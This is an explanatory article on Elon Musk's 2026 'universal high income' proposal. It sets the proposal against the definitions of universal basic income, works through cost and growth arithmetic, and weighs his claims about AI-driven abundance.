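# Universal High Income and Universal Basic Income: What Elon Musk's April 2026 Proposal Means

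## What Musk proposed and what a basic income is

Universal high income is Elon Musk's name for a payment to everyone that would support a high standard of living, not just cover basic needs. Musk runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, founded the AI company xAI and owns the social network X. On 17 April 2026 he wrote on X that the US federal government should make such payments to deal with unemployment caused by AI. The phrase adapts universal basic income (UBI), an older idea whose established definition is a regular cash payment to every individual, with no means test and no work requirement. Several governments have run trials of similar payments. None has tried a universal high income, and Musk has described it only in short posts and spoken remarks, so much of the argument is about what he meant.

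### The post of 17 April 2026

In his two-sentence post, Musk recommended "Universal HIGH INCOME via checks issued by the Federal government" as the best answer to unemployment caused by AI. He predicted that AI and robotics would produce goods and services "far in excess of the ...", so there would be no inflation. International Business Times Australia's *Elon Musk Advocates Universal High Income Government Checks* (2026) prints the full post and reports that it received more than 11 million views.

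In the first sentence, Musk recommends a policy, and in the second he forecasts how the economy will behave. A reader can accept the recommendation without the forecast, as Karl Widerquist does in *What Elon Musk Gets Right and Wrong About Universal Basic Income*. Widerquist has argued for UBI for decades and agrees that a government check is the right instrument. He calls the inflation forecast possible but naïve, and would tax wealthier people to limit inflation.

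Widerquist also dates the post to Thursday 16 April, but Fox Business' *Elon Musk backs ‘universal high income’ to combat AI job losses* puts it shortly after midnight on Friday 17 April. Both refer to the same post, and the dates probably differ because Widerquist signed his reply from New Orleans, where clocks run an hour behind New York's.

Musk left out nearly everything a legislator would need. He named no amount, and the word "high" is the only guide to the size. Semafor's *Elon Musk wants to give everyone “universal high income”* summarizes the idea as everyone living the good life in a penthouse, which puts no figure on the check. He did not say who would qualify, or whether children and resident foreigners would count. "Universal" suggests everyone, but his stated purpose was to deal with unemployment, and Particle's *Musk Pushes 'Universal High Income' Government Checks to Offset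 AI Job Losses* describes the checks as being for people who lose work to AI, a narrower scheme than his wording implies. He mentioned no tax, and his remark about the money supply hints that the government might create the money, though he did not say so. He gave no start date, no level of unemployment at which payments would begin, and no bill.

Some news reports added ideas that are not in Musk's post. International Business Times Australia called the checks a "practical bridge" to a new economy, and Fox Business wrote that many supporters of universal high income want to end the need to work entirely. Musk has, however, said on other occasions that work will become optional.

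### The definition of a basic income

The usual definition of UBI comes from the Basic Income Earth Network, an international organization that dates from 1986. Its *About basic income* defines UBI as "a periodic cash payment unconditionally delivered to all on an individual basis", with no means test or work requirement. The wording has stood since the network's 2016 General Assembly (Basic Income Earth Network, 2020).

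The network's definition has five features. The payment is periodic, such as monthly, so a single grant on someone's eighteenth birthday is not a basic income. It is paid in cash, which lets recipients decide what to buy and excludes food parcels, free services and vouchers for a particular use. It is individual, so each member of a couple is paid separately and no payment goes to the household. It is universal, so the rich and the employed receive it too. It is also unconditional, so nobody has to prove that they are poor, take a job or show that they are willing to take one. Unemployment benefit is therefore not a basic income where claimants must look for work.

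The network leaves other matters to whoever drafts a proposal, including the amount, the funding source and any cuts to other benefits.

Musk's proposal clearly has two of the five features of a basic income: it would pay cash, by check, and it would be "universal," meaning that everyone would get it. The word "income" suggests regular payments, though he did not say how often they would come. He also did not say whether the checks would go to each person or each household, or whether recipients would have to look for work.

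### How a guaranteed minimum income differs

People often confuse UBI with a guaranteed minimum income, which tops up low incomes to a set level and shrinks as other income rises. The Canadian province of Ontario ran a trial of this kind and called it a "Basic Income" pilot. A single person could receive up to $16,989 a year, less 50 percent of anything they earned, according to an explainer on the London School of Economics (LSE) blog. A stricter version would reduce the payment by a full dollar for each dollar of wages.

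The table compares both versions with a UBI of the same size, for a person with no wage and a person who earns $10,000 a year. All figures are before tax.

| Scheme | No wage: payment | No wage: total income | $10,000 wage: payment | $10,000 wage: total income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum income, full top-up | $16,989 | $16,989 | $6,989 | $16,989 |
| Minimum income, Ontario's terms | $16,989 | $16,989 | $11,989 | $21,989 |
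| UBI | $16,989 | $16,989 | $16,989 | $26,989 |

The person without a wage gets the same amount under all three schemes, but the worker's total income depends on the scheme. Under the full top-up, a worker who earns $10,000 is no better off than one who earns nothing. Under Ontario's terms, the payment falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned and reaches zero at earnings of $33,978. A UBI stays the same however much the worker earns. In an American example from Scott Santens's *Universal Basic Income or Universal High Income?*, a worker who earns $50,000 and receives a UBI of $15,000 has $65,000 before tax.

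Tax can close much of this gap. If the government funded the UBI with a 50 percent tax on wages, the worker in the table would pay $5,000 in tax and end up with $21,989, the same as under Ontario's terms. The two programs would still differ in procedure. Under a UBI, the government pays everyone the full amount and recovers some of it later through tax, whereas under a guaranteed minimum income it has to find out what people earn before it knows what to pay them.

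The contrast also depends on people having other income. If AI took every job, as Musk has sometimes predicted, both schemes would pay the same to anyone who had lived on wages alone, and would differ only for people with income from property or investments.

Ontario's pilot also fell short of the definition because the payment depended on the household. A couple could receive up to $24,027, while two single people could receive up to $33,978 between them.

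Stanford's *What is Basic Income?* uses a third term, "guaranteed income", for a regular, unconditional cash payment to selected residents of a community. The payment need not shrink as earnings rise, but it is not a UBI because only some people get it.

### Musk's wording from 2016 to 2026

Musk has talked about a universal payment for about ten years. He began calling it "high" instead of "basic" in 2023, but did not say until 2026 that the federal government should send the checks.

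Musk told CNBC on 4 November 2016 that there was "a pretty good chance" automation would lead to a universal basic income "or something like that", and that he was not sure what else one would do (Morris, *Elon Musk Thinks Automation Will Lead to a Universal Basic Income*, 2016). In 2018 he posted that universal income would become necessary over time (McGlauflin and Abrams, *Elon Musk says AI will remove need for jobs*, 2023). When Tesla presented its plan for a humanoid robot in August 2021, Business Insider reported him saying that physical work would one day be a choice and that in the long term there would have to be a universal basic income. "But not right now," he added, because the robot did not work yet; Inverse included this qualifier in its account. In all three cases he treated the payment as something that job losses would eventually make necessary.

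Musk added the word "high" on 18 September 2023, while discussing AI safety with the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. Fortune (2023) reported that he described a "very positive scenario" for AI that sounded to him like heaven, in which people have whatever they want and do not need to work. He said he would not call the result universal basic income; Santens quotes him as calling it "probably universal high income". On 2 November he told Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, "We won't have universal basic income, we'll have universal high income." *Elon Musk says AI will create a future* (Taylor, 2023) reports this remark and his reason for it, that everyone would have access to the technology. On that account, people would become rich because AI works for them, and governments would not need to send them money.

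He said much the same at the VivaTech conference in Paris in May 2024. In a "benign scenario", he said, probably nobody would have a job, there would be no shortage of goods or services, and there would be universal high income. *Elon Musk predicts jobs will become 'kinda like a hobby'* (Pringle, 2024) reports that he put the chance of that scenario at about 80 percent. Fortune (2025) pointed out that he had not explained how the system would work. In November 2025 he guessed that money would "stop being relevant" if AI and robotics kept improving for long enough, which seems at odds with his April 2026 proposal to mail people checks.

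In the April post, Musk named a payer and a means of payment for the first time. He also recommended the policy, whereas earlier he had mostly predicted an outcome. International Business Times Australia judged the post his most explicit endorsement of federal checks.

He repeated the recommendation in June, in a reply on X to a discussion about government oversight of AI. "Better just to send money directly to the people from the Treasury," he wrote, and he said the United States could end up with deflation (falling prices). The American Bazaar's *Elon Musk proposes direct Treasury payments to Americans in AI-driven economy* (2026) noted that he again gave no policy framework, funding mechanism or timeline.

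In July the idea was back in the news mainly because people other than Musk were discussing it. *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders* (Knight, 2026), an article on the Basic Income Earth Network's site, counted Musk among the AI industry's supporters of a basic income and quoted his prediction of a universal high income.

Musk returned to the idea on 29 September 2026, beside President Donald Trump outside the West Wing of the White House. He told reporters that the most likely result of AI was an "age of abundance" with a universal high income instead of a basic one. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI, or SI, pardon me” will give you better healthcare*, recounts that when Musk promised everyone better medical care than he has himself, a reporter called out that this would not help people without a job. Musk answered, "Jobs have always changed." Kanchwala (2026), in *'Most Likely Outcome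 Is An Age Of Abundance'*, took him to mean that jobs would evolve rather than disappear. That outlook is milder than the one in April, when unemployment was his only reason for the checks.

Two months later, on 25 November, he pledged two SpaceX shares to every child in America, a gift that Berkowitz (2026) valued at $18 billion in *Musk makes $18 billion SpaceX stock pledge for every kid in America*. SpaceX will issue new shares to cover half of it, according to Lin (2026) in *Elon Musk vows SpaceX share for 'all kids in America every year'*. The gift is private stock for children, so it is neither the federal check he proposed in April nor a basic income.

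### The response from governments and lawmakers

No government body has adopted the proposal. The news aggregator Particle found no bill, funding plan or administrative blueprint after the April post, and no response from the White House or federal agencies. Its summary is weak evidence by itself, but news coverage up to early December 2026 also reports no bill for a universal high income. Andrew Yang, who holds no office but ran for president in 2020 on a promise of UBI, did respond to Musk within days. Fox Business quotes him as wanting universal income "ASAP".

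The most senior official to side with Musk is Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, whose department would presumably send the checks. On 27 July, Fox News host Sean Hannity asked Bessent whether he believed a different forecast of Musk's, that AI will produce so much wealth that Americans need not save for retirement. "I do, but I think I would change the timeline," Bessent replied, according to Raw Story's *Bessent says Americans won't need retirement savings* (2026). He endorsed the forecast about wealth but did not propose any payments.

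Raw Story's *'Delusional': Elon Musk's latest vow bashed as pie in the sky* (2026) found no senator who shared the retirement forecast. The Republican Josh Hawley said he would be satisfied if AI "didn't take all the jobs". He and the Democrat Mark Warner have a bill, the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, that would collect information on the jobs AI creates and destroys but would pay nothing to people who lose their jobs.

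Rogelberg (2026) reported in *Musk's fantasy for a future where work is optional* that the British minister Jason Stockwood has said the government is weighing a basic income for workers displaced by AI. Stockwood was speaking more than two months before Musk's post, and the income he described would go only to those workers.

*The Make Billionaires Pay Their Fair Share Act* (Sanders and Khanna, 2026), a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Ro Khanna, proposes a direct payment of $3,000 to every man, woman and child in a household that makes $150,000 or less. The income limit is a means test, so this is not a UBI. It also appears to be a single payment, since the $959 billion set aside would cover about 320 million people once. The money would come from a 5 percent annual tax on the wealth of 938 billionaires. Sanders and Khanna put Musk's fortune at more than $830 billion,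 so he would owe over $41 billion a year.

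## Whether a high income is a different thing from a basic income

Whether a high income differs from a basic income depends partly on what "basic" means. It can mean enough to cover basic needs such as food and rent, and a high income is more than that. It can also mean a base of any size that other income is added to, in which case a universal high income is a large UBI. Widerquist draws this distinction in his reply to Musk's April post and concludes that Musk has renamed an old idea. People who think the difference is real point to the size of the payment and the purpose it would have to serve if paid work disappeared.

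### Two readings of "basic"

If the government paid every American $6,000 a month with no conditions, the payment would be a basic income in the sense of a base, because everyone would receive it and could earn more on top. It would not be one if "basic" means just enough to live on, because most people can get by on less than $72,000 a year.

Some UBI advocates want the definition to require a payment that covers at least basic needs. That requirement sets a minimum but no maximum, so a high income meets it too. Widerquist therefore writes that a universal high income "qualifies as UBI under any going definition I know of".

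Musk talks as if a basic income had an upper limit. Santens quotes his post of 25 December 2023: "There will be universal high income, not basic, in a positive AI future." Musk posted nearly the same words in May 2024. The contrast makes sense only if a basic income has to be small, and many people understand it that way. Hilotin (2026), in *Elon Musk*, describes UBI as a payment large enough for a "basic financial floor" and calls Musk's phrase deliberately different.

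Advocates disagree about whether the definition of basic income should include a minimum amount. Widerquist (2024), in *The Debate Over the Definition of Basic Income*, reports that some national organizations require a payment people can live on, while the Basic Income Earth Network accepts any amount. Those who want a minimum fear that governments will use the name for a small grant that replaces better benefits. Widerquist would leave the amount out, partly because a small grant can be a step toward a larger one. He prefers to call a basic income "full" if it is enough to live on and "partial" if it is not.

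"High" could be another adjective of this kind. Widerquist compares a definition of basic income that includes a minimum amount to the term "living wage", and one that leaves it out to "minimum wage". A living wage is still a wage, but the name indicates roughly how much an employer should pay. "Universal high income" could also indicate an amount, but "high" is much vaguer than "living", since an economist can estimate the cost of living in Ohio but not how much income counts as "high".

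### How the April post fits the definition

Musk's post covers only part of the network's five-feature definition, and reporters filled in the rest in conflicting ways. eWeek's *Elon Musk Proposes ‘Universal High Income’ to Combat Rising AI Unemployment* (2026) describes "recurring checks to every citizen". Business Today, an Indian magazine, also says the checks would go to all citizens, and describes the idea as money with "no strings attached". The Washington Times (2026), in an article written with AI assistance, describes payments to Americans "displaced" by AI. Hamilton (2026), in *Musk’s ‘universal high income’ serves tech oligarchs more than workers*, also interprets the proposal as covering people who lose their jobs to AI.

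| Feature | Musk's April post | What press accounts added |
|---|---|---|
| Periodic | Implied by "income"; no interval | eWeek: recurring checks |
| Cash | Stated: "checks" | Nothing |
| Individual | Omitted | eWeek: a check for every citizen |
| Universal | Stated, but the purpose is to deal with unemployment | eWeek and Business Today: all citizens. The Washington Times and Hamilton: people who lose work to AI |
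| Unconditional | "Universal" implies no means test; nothing on a work requirement | Business Today: no strings attached |

The words "recurring", "citizen" and "displaced" do not appear in the post, and adding them would describe different programs. Regular checks for every citizen would be close to a UBI, while checks for displaced workers would be a generous unemployment benefit. Adding "citizen" also narrows the proposal by excluding foreigners who live and pay taxes in the United States.

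### Whether an employed doctor gets the check

A doctor who earns $250,000 a year and whose job AI has not affected would get the check under a UBI but nothing from a program only for displaced workers.

An opinion article in The Jerusalem Post applies Musk's phrase to a negative income tax, a guaranteed minimum income paid through the tax system that shrinks to nothing for high earners. The article proposes raising the income floor as AI increases tax revenue, until it reaches an upper-middle-class income, and calls the result "universal high income incarnate". The program would guarantee everyone a high income, but people who already earn one would receive no payment.

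Musk gave unemployment as his reason for the checks but did not make it a condition for receiving one, so his wording favors paying the doctor. A government can choose to pay everyone to be sure of reaching the people who lose their jobs.

Paying everyone also avoids difficult decisions about who qualifies. If only displaced workers did, officials would have to decide whether a person lost a job because of AI or something else. They would also need rules for a graduate who never found a first job and a doctor who kept her job but earns less because software now reads the scans. Pay cuts may be a more common harm than job losses. In his reply to Musk, Widerquist argues that automation's main effects have been low wages, inequality and insecure work, and that unemployment is no higher than in the 1960s despite half a century of automation. If he is right, a benefit for the unemployed would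 miss most of the people who need it.

### The case that "high income" is a rebranding

Widerquist calls universal high income "little more than a rebranding" of UBI. He thinks Musk wants to sound more progressive than UBI's supporters but is describing "really just a good UBI". Santens, who also campaigns for UBI, made the same argument in 2024, writing that a payment that met the five conditions would be a basic income whether it was $100 a month or $100,000 a year. Knight also treats Musk's version as a basic income pushed "to the extreme".

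All three want a basic income, so they have an interest in claiming a famous supporter. But an opponent classifies the proposal the same way. Reason's *Elon Musk's Mistaken Call for a 'Universal High Income'* (2026) rejects a universal income "regardless of whether it's basic or 'HIGH'", and makes the same objections to both.

Santens also accuses Musk of using "high" to put off action. Many people, he writes, fear that machines will take their jobs and UBI will trap them on perhaps $1,300 a month with no way to earn more. Musk wants to sell robots and self-driving vehicles that replace workers, so he has a reason to calm that fear by promising a large sum. Today's economy cannot pay everyone that much, so the promise does not yet require any action, including higher taxes on Musk.

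Santens wants to start now with $15,000 a year for each adult and $5,000 for each child, which he says would virtually abolish poverty in the United States. He calculates from a RAND Corporation study that a small UBI begun in the 1970s would have reached $1,144 a month by 2020 if it had grown with productivity. He also warns against waiting for mass unemployment, which may never come. If people who lose their jobs keep finding worse-paid ones, unemployment might stay at 5 percent while most jobs no longer cover the cost of living.

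Santens infers Musk's motive and offers no direct evidence for it. He also wrote this two years before Musk recommended federal checks. His accusation of delay still fits the April post, because Musk gave no start date and proposed no tax.

### The case for a real difference

The main argument that the two are different concerns the payment's purpose. Most UBI proposals set the amount at or below the poverty line because their designers expect people to have other income. Andrew Yang proposed $1,000 a month in his 2020 campaign. Santens's $15,000 a year is just under the poverty line he uses, which is $1,255 a month, or $15,060 a year. A payment of that size can help someone leave an abusive partner or a bad job, or study for a while, but it still leaves them a strong reason to look for paid work.

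A basic income would do much less for people who could never work again. A programmer who used to earn $120,000 would have to live on $12,000 or $15,000 for good. Nobody would starve, but millions could form a permanent underclass beneath those who still had jobs or owned property. To prevent that, the payment would have to be several times larger, enough to replace wages rather than supplement them. On this view, "high" means that the government sets the amount by the income people have lost rather than the minimum they need.

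UBI advocates can reply that this is an argument for a larger UBI. The definition doesn't require the payment to be low, and Santens wants it to grow with the economy. A universal high income is therefore a form of UBI. But a $15,000 payment would still be inadequate for someone with no prospect of work, so supporters who want only a poverty-line UBI have not yet addressed the problem Musk raises.

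A higher payment would not fully remove the underclass either. Widerquist points out that a person with no income except the UBI has the lowest income of any citizen. This is true at any amount. If everyone received $100,000, people with no other income would be comfortable but would still have the lowest incomes.

The size of the payment may also change how people behave. Reason argues that unconditional cash leads people to work less, and to stop altogether if the payment is large enough. It also warns that a universal income would keep people at home just when they needed to move into new kinds of work. This objection is stronger against a high income than against a poverty-line UBI, since few people would give up a good salary for $15,000 a year. But no government has paid everyone the equivalent of a professional salary, so any estimate of how many would quit extrapolates from much smaller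 payments.

Another possible difference is that "high" may describe what the money buys. Semafor explains the idea as robots and AI bringing costs down until everyone can afford the good life. If prices fell by 90 percent, a check for $15,000 would buy what $150,000 buys today, so a payment that is basic in dollars could provide a high standard of living. But in the April post, Musk predicted only that there would be no inflation, and if prices don't fall, the check itself has to be large.

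### What a high payment would cost

Because Musk named no amount, anyone who estimates the cost has to choose one. For "a basic UHI" in India, Business Today chose 7,500 rupees a year, which is less than $100. Even that would cost 10.5 trillion rupees, nearly ten times the country's health budget.

Gross cost, the sum of all the payments, is easy to compare with the size of the economy. It equals the payment times the population. GDP, the value of everything a country produces in a year, equals GDP per head times the population. The population cancels out:

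gross cost as a share of GDP = payment per person ÷ GDP per head

Santens put US GDP per head at about $6,900 a month in 2024, or $82,800 a year. The official figure for 2025 is $90,012, according to *Gross domestic product per capita*, a FRED data series from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. The table uses both figures. Its last column shows the result if output per head were ten times its 2025 level and the payment stayed the same in today's dollars.

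| Yearly payment to each person | Share of GDP, Santens's 2024 figure | Share of GDP, 2025 figure | Share if output were ten times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15,000 | 18% | 17% | 1.7% |
| $50,000 | 60% | 56% | 5.6% |
| $100,000 | 121% | 111% | 11% |

At $15,000, the checks would be expensive but possible. At $50,000, they would equal more than half of GDP, leaving about $40,000 per head for wages, profits, investment and public services. Santens argues that if a person without a job got $50,000 and a doctor earned only $30,000 more, too few people would train as doctors while doctors are still needed. At $100,000, the checks would exceed GDP, so no tax could leave every person with that much to spend.

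These figures include payments to children. If only adults were paid (about 79 percent of Americans), the 2025 shares would fall to 44 percent for $50,000 and 87 percent for $100,000. Both would still far exceed anything the United States has tried.

The economist Sanjeev Sanyal, a former adviser to India's finance minister, wrote that Musk's plan "will bankrupt any government that attempts it", as eWeek reports. The arithmetic supports this claim for a universal payment of $100,000 in today's economy, but not for universal payments of every size. If output grew tenfold, the $100,000 payment would take 11 percent of GDP, or 12 percent using Santens's older figure.

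FRED's *Real gross domestic product per capita* shows output per person, after inflation, rising 1.8 percent over the year to the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, it would take about 129 years to grow tenfold. BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) puts total growth in the third quarter alone at a much stronger annual rate of 4.3 percent. Even if that pace continued, total output would take about 55 years to grow tenfold. Musk's proposal therefore relies on AI raising growth far above either rate.

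Even then, $100,000 might not seem high. Santens's poverty line was 18 percent of GDP per head in 2024. In an economy ten times larger, $100,000 would be only 11 percent of GDP per head. People living on it could buy far more than poor Americans can today, but they would be further below the average.

### Gross and net cost

In his reply to Musk, Widerquist cites a much lower figure from a study he wrote with Jack Rossbach, which puts the cost of a UBI large enough to end official poverty at 2.67 percent of GDP. The UBI would pay $16,000 a year for each adult and $8,000 for each child. The formula above puts the cost of those payments at around 17 percent of GDP. The study's figure is lower because it counts only net cost, which is the money that moves from people who pay in more than they receive to people who receive more than they pay in.

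A program's gross cost can be far larger than its net cost. If the government gave every American $1 million and taxed each of them $1 million on the same day, the gross cost would be about $340 trillion, more than ten times GDP, but the net cost would be zero because nobody would be richer or poorer.

Widerquist and Rossbach assume a 50 percent surtax on all other income, which stops once it has taken back the whole payment. For a single adult, that break-even point is $32,000.

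| Other income | UBI received | Surtax paid | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $16,000 | $0 | $16,000 |
| $16,000 | $16,000 | $8,000 | $8,000 |
| $32,000 | $16,000 | $16,000 | $0 |
| $250,000 | $16,000 | $16,000 | $0 |

The doctor with $250,000 gives back her whole check, as do about two-thirds of Americans. The other third, about 130 million people, receive more than they give back. Their net gains total $783.7 billion in 2024, which is the 2.67 percent figure. The program's gross cost is $4.86 trillion.

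Widerquist and Rossbach do not specify which taxes would raise the $783.7 billion. The doctor would probably pay some of them and so lose money overall. Widerquist and Rossbach also do not estimate how many people would work less because of the surtax, which would take 50 cents of each extra dollar earned by a worker below the break-even point, on top of existing taxes. So 2.67 percent is a fair measure of how much money would change hands, but not of the program's full effect on the economy.

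It is also a poor guide to the cost of a high income, because net cost rises faster than the payment. When Widerquist and Rossbach raise the payment by half, to $24,000 per adult and $12,000 per child, the net cost goes up about two and a half times, to 6.59 percent of GDP. Each person who already gained now gains more, and the break-even income for a single adult rises to $48,000, so more people gain. With a payment of $50,000, the break-even income would be $100,000, which is more than GDP per head. Most people would then be net recipients, and a minority would have to pay for them.

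Widerquist says 9 percent of GDP would pay for "a pretty high UBI". Extending the trend between his two estimates suggests about $28,000 per adult, which is well above the poverty line but far too little for a life of luxury.

Mass unemployment, the situation Musk says the checks are for, would weaken the net-cost argument further. The estimate is low because most Americans have wages from which the surtax can recover the payment. If AI took those wages away, the surtax would recover little, and the net cost of a poverty-line UBI would rise toward its gross cost. The money would have to come from whoever owned the machines.

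### The highest sustainable income

Some UBI advocates already have a rule for how high the payment should be. Widerquist writes that he and Philippe Van Parijs, the Belgian philosopher who co-founded the Basic Income Earth Network, have argued for decades for the "highest-sustainable UBI", the largest payment the economy can keep up year after year. Neither thought a payment of that size needed a new name.

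UBI is limited by its effect on output. Spending a larger share of GDP on it requires higher taxes, and at some point people work and invest so much less that each check gets smaller. Suppose, for illustration, that output falls by 1 percent for each percentage point of GDP the government pays out. Starting from 2025 GDP of $90,012 per head, paying out a quarter of output would give each person about $16,900, and paying out half would give about $22,500. Paying out three-quarters would give about $16,900 again, because output would have fallen by three-quarters. The highest sustainable UBI in this example is therefore about $22,500.

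Nobody knows where the real peak is. Santens suggests starting at 25 percent of GDP per head, a figure he credits to Van Parijs's 1995 book *Real Freedom for All*. At 2025 GDP per head, that would be about $1,875 a month. He guesses that the best share today is above 18 percent and might be as high as 33 percent. He would find it by starting near the poverty line and raising the payment step by step.

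Automation would move the peak, because people could stop working with less harm to output if machines did more of the work. In the same illustration, if output fell only half as fast, paying out half of it would give each person about $33,800, and paying out three-quarters would give $42,200. Santens expects the upper limit to rise to 50 percent of GDP per head or more in a highly automated economy, where GDP would also be larger. Under Van Parijs's rule, a basic income would then become a high income without a change of policy or name. The rule also gives a government a way to tell when the check is too big, which Musk has not offered.

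## Abundance and the penthouse for everyone

On 18 April 2026, the day after his post about federal checks, Musk answered a skeptic on X who had written that if everybody has a billion dollars, "nobody really does", and had asked what would decide who gets the penthouse suite once money means nothing. "Actually, AI/Robotics will mean everyone can have a penthouse if they want," Musk replied. He predicted that the output of goods and services would be "several orders of magnitude higher than today's economy" and recommended Iain M. Banks's Culture novels as the best picture of that future. He then asked what future the user wanted and said "amazing abundance" seemed best to him. NDTV's *Elon Musk Envisions A Future Where "Everyone Can Have A Penthouse"* prints the exchange, and Barchart's *Elon Musk says everyone can have a penthouse if they want* gives the date.

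The user asked how people would allocate something there is only one of. Musk replied that there would be plenty of penthouses. Whether that answers the question depends on how "penthouse" is defined.

### How the Culture allocates goods

The Culture is a fictional civilization of thirty trillion people spread across the galaxy. In *A Few Notes on the Culture*, Banks (1994) explains that its factories run themselves and that human work is more like play or a hobby. People can have almost any good or service they want. The Culture has no laws, so manners restrain people, and someone who behaves badly stops getting invited to parties. Very powerful AIs called Minds run most of the ships and habitats, and citizens settle public questions by referendum. Banks also says he believes a planned economy can be more productive than a market, and morally better.

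The Culture doesn't send out checks because it doesn't use money. *POP culture*, an essay on the novels, cites a Culture adage that money is a sign of poverty. Musk similarly guesses that money will stop being relevant. When the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis asked whether money was starting to matter less just as Musk became a multi-trillionaire, Musk answered, "Yeah, pretty much," according to Fortune (2026).

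Even in these novels, some things stay scarce. The blog Economic Science Fiction quotes a passage from *Look to Windward* (2000) about a concert that far more people want to attend than the hall can hold. The Minds could presumably stream it to everyone, but people want to be in the hall. To get tickets, they invite guests they can't stand to dinner, trade sexual favors and agree to pregnancies. Eventually they trade promises of future favors in a way that "sounds remarkably like money".

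### The argument in four premises

Musk has not set out his argument step by step. To get from AI to a penthouse for everyone, he needs four premises:

1. Machines will do nearly all the work.
2. Output will rise a hundredfold or more as a result.
3. Machines can make more of whatever people want.
4. The extra output will reach everyone.

All four have to be true. Output could rise a thousandfold and still leave most people without a penthouse if a few owners kept the gains, or if people wanted a particular view.

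### Whether machines can do nearly all the work

Even if machines do nearly all the labor, the part left to people limits how much output can grow. Suppose machines take over 95 percent of the labor behind every product, and people still do the other 5 percent at today's speed. The same workforce could then produce at most 20 times as much. A hundredfold rise would require the human part to shrink to 1 percent, and a thousandfold rise to 0.1 percent. A few slow steps, such as wiring old buildings or inspecting new ones, could hold back everything that depends on them.

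*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) states this worry mathematically. It defines a task as a bottleneck if, whenever output grows without limit, either the amount of that task or the value of doing a little more of it must also grow without limit. If even one essential physical task were impossible to automate at any cost, people would still have work however much computing power the economy had. But the paper assumes that physical bottlenecks exist, and does not identify a task that robots will never master.

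Most economists doubt that work will disappear soon. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports a survey of 69 leading economists, along with AI experts, skilled forecasters and members of the public. The economists gave a 14 percent chance to a "rapid" scenario in which, by 2030, AI can run a business as well as a competent chief executive and robots do nearly all household and industrial tasks faster than people. Even in that scenario, their median forecast was that 55 percent of adults would still be working or looking for work in 2050, compared with 62.6 percent in 2025. The survey closed in February 2026, so the forecasts don't reflect AI developments since then.

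According to Hilotin, Musk argued at the White House in September that AI would increase demand for human labor, which conflicts with this premise. Output could still rise a great deal if people moved into jobs where customers prefer a human, but machines would then not be doing nearly all the work.

### How fast output would have to grow

An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, and "several" usually means at least three, so Musk's reply implies a thousandfold increase in output. A hundredfold increase is a cautious reading. He made a more modest claim at Tesla's 2025 shareholder meeting, while talking about Optimus, the company's humanoid robot. According to Sherwood News' *The wildest stuff Elon Musk said at Tesla's shareholder meeting*, he said AI and robotics could increase the global economy "by a factor of 10 or maybe 100", with no obvious limit.

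At the 4.3 percent annual rate that Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, reported for the third quarter of 2026, the number of years needed for a hundredfold rise is

ln(100) ÷ ln(1.043) ≈ 109.

To become 100 times larger in 20 years, the economy would have to grow by about 26 percent every year, because 1.26 to the 20th power is roughly 100. The table shows the same calculation for other growth rates.

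| Yearly growth | Where the rate comes from | Years to 10 times | Years to 100 times | Years to 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | Economists' median forecast | 93 | 186 | 280 |
| 3.5% | Economists, rapid AI progress, 2050 | 67 | 134 | 201 |
| 4.3% | US, third quarter of 2026 | 55 | 109 | 164 |
| 5.3% | AI experts, rapid AI progress, 2050 | 45 | 89 | 134 |
| 7% | Top of economists' likely range, rapid AI progress, 2050 | 34 | 68 | 102 |
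| 18% | Explosive growth scenario for the world | 14 | 28 | 42 |
| 26% | Rate needed for 100 times in 20 years | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| 100% | Musk's "triple-digit" growth | 3 | 7 | 10 |

The economists' figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, and the AI experts' forecast comes from Morningstar's *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect*. The 18 percent scenario is the fastest of several that *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares. In the slowest, based on the work of the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu, AI adds about 0.12 percentage points a year. Most published estimates are closer to Acemoglu's than to Musk's. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) tabulates estimates of how much AI will add to annual productivity growth, which range from 0.1 to about 2 percentage points.

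Even 4.3 percent may not last. IANS's *US revises third-quarter growth up to 4.3 pc* (2026) reports that output rose 1.1 percent in the quarter, which comes to 4.3 percent if the pace continues for a year. The previous quarter's annual rate was only 2.2 percent. Growth averaged about 4 percent a year during the long boom after the Second World War.

On 24 December 2025, Musk posted that double-digit economic growth was coming "within 12 to 18 months" and that triple-digit growth was possible in about five years, the cryptocurrency news site ForkLog reported. The day before, official figures had put growth in the third quarter of 2025 at 4.3 percent, according to Stocktwits' *World's Richest Person Elon Musk Sees Double-Digit US Growth Within 18 Months*. A year later, the figure is again 4.3 percent. Growth would have to more than double by June 2027 for his double-digit forecast to come true.

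The economists in the survey expected less for several reasons. Electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity after people began using them widely. Power plants, data centers and robot factories take years to build. Some also pointed out that no developed economy has sustained double-digit growth.

No past economy had machines that could replace nearly all workers, though, so history is a weaker guide if such machines arrive. Economists have begun to model that case, but their models leave out some obstacles. *GATE* (2025), a growth model from the research group Epoch AI, accounts for tasks that depend on each other and for resources in fixed supply, but not yet for regulations that stop firms from automating certain jobs.

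A hundredfold rise is possible within a long lifetime, since it would take 68 years at 7 percent annual growth. But for the rise to come soon enough to help people who lose their jobs in the next decade, growth would have to be far higher than these economists consider likely.

### The penthouse as comfort and as the top floor

One buyer may want a penthouse for its large rooms, terrace, good light, quiet and expensive kitchen, while another may want to live above everyone else. If machines could build cheaply enough, they could satisfy the first buyer and anyone else with the same taste, because large rooms are no worse when the neighbors have them too. In Moneywise's *Elon Musk says AI will create so much wealth*, the futurist Ray Kurzweil makes a similar point about mobile phones, saying that the rich bought the early, bad ones and that by the time phones were good, about three-quarters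 of the world had one.

Machines can't do the same for the second buyer. Shahan (2026), in *Elon Musk's Extremely Confusing Comments On "Universal HIGH INCOME"*, objects that a penthouse is traditionally on the highest floor, and asks how everyone can have one while nobody lives in the cheaper apartments underneath. The second buyer would not want a bungalow, even if builders put up only one-story buildings so that every home was on the top floor.

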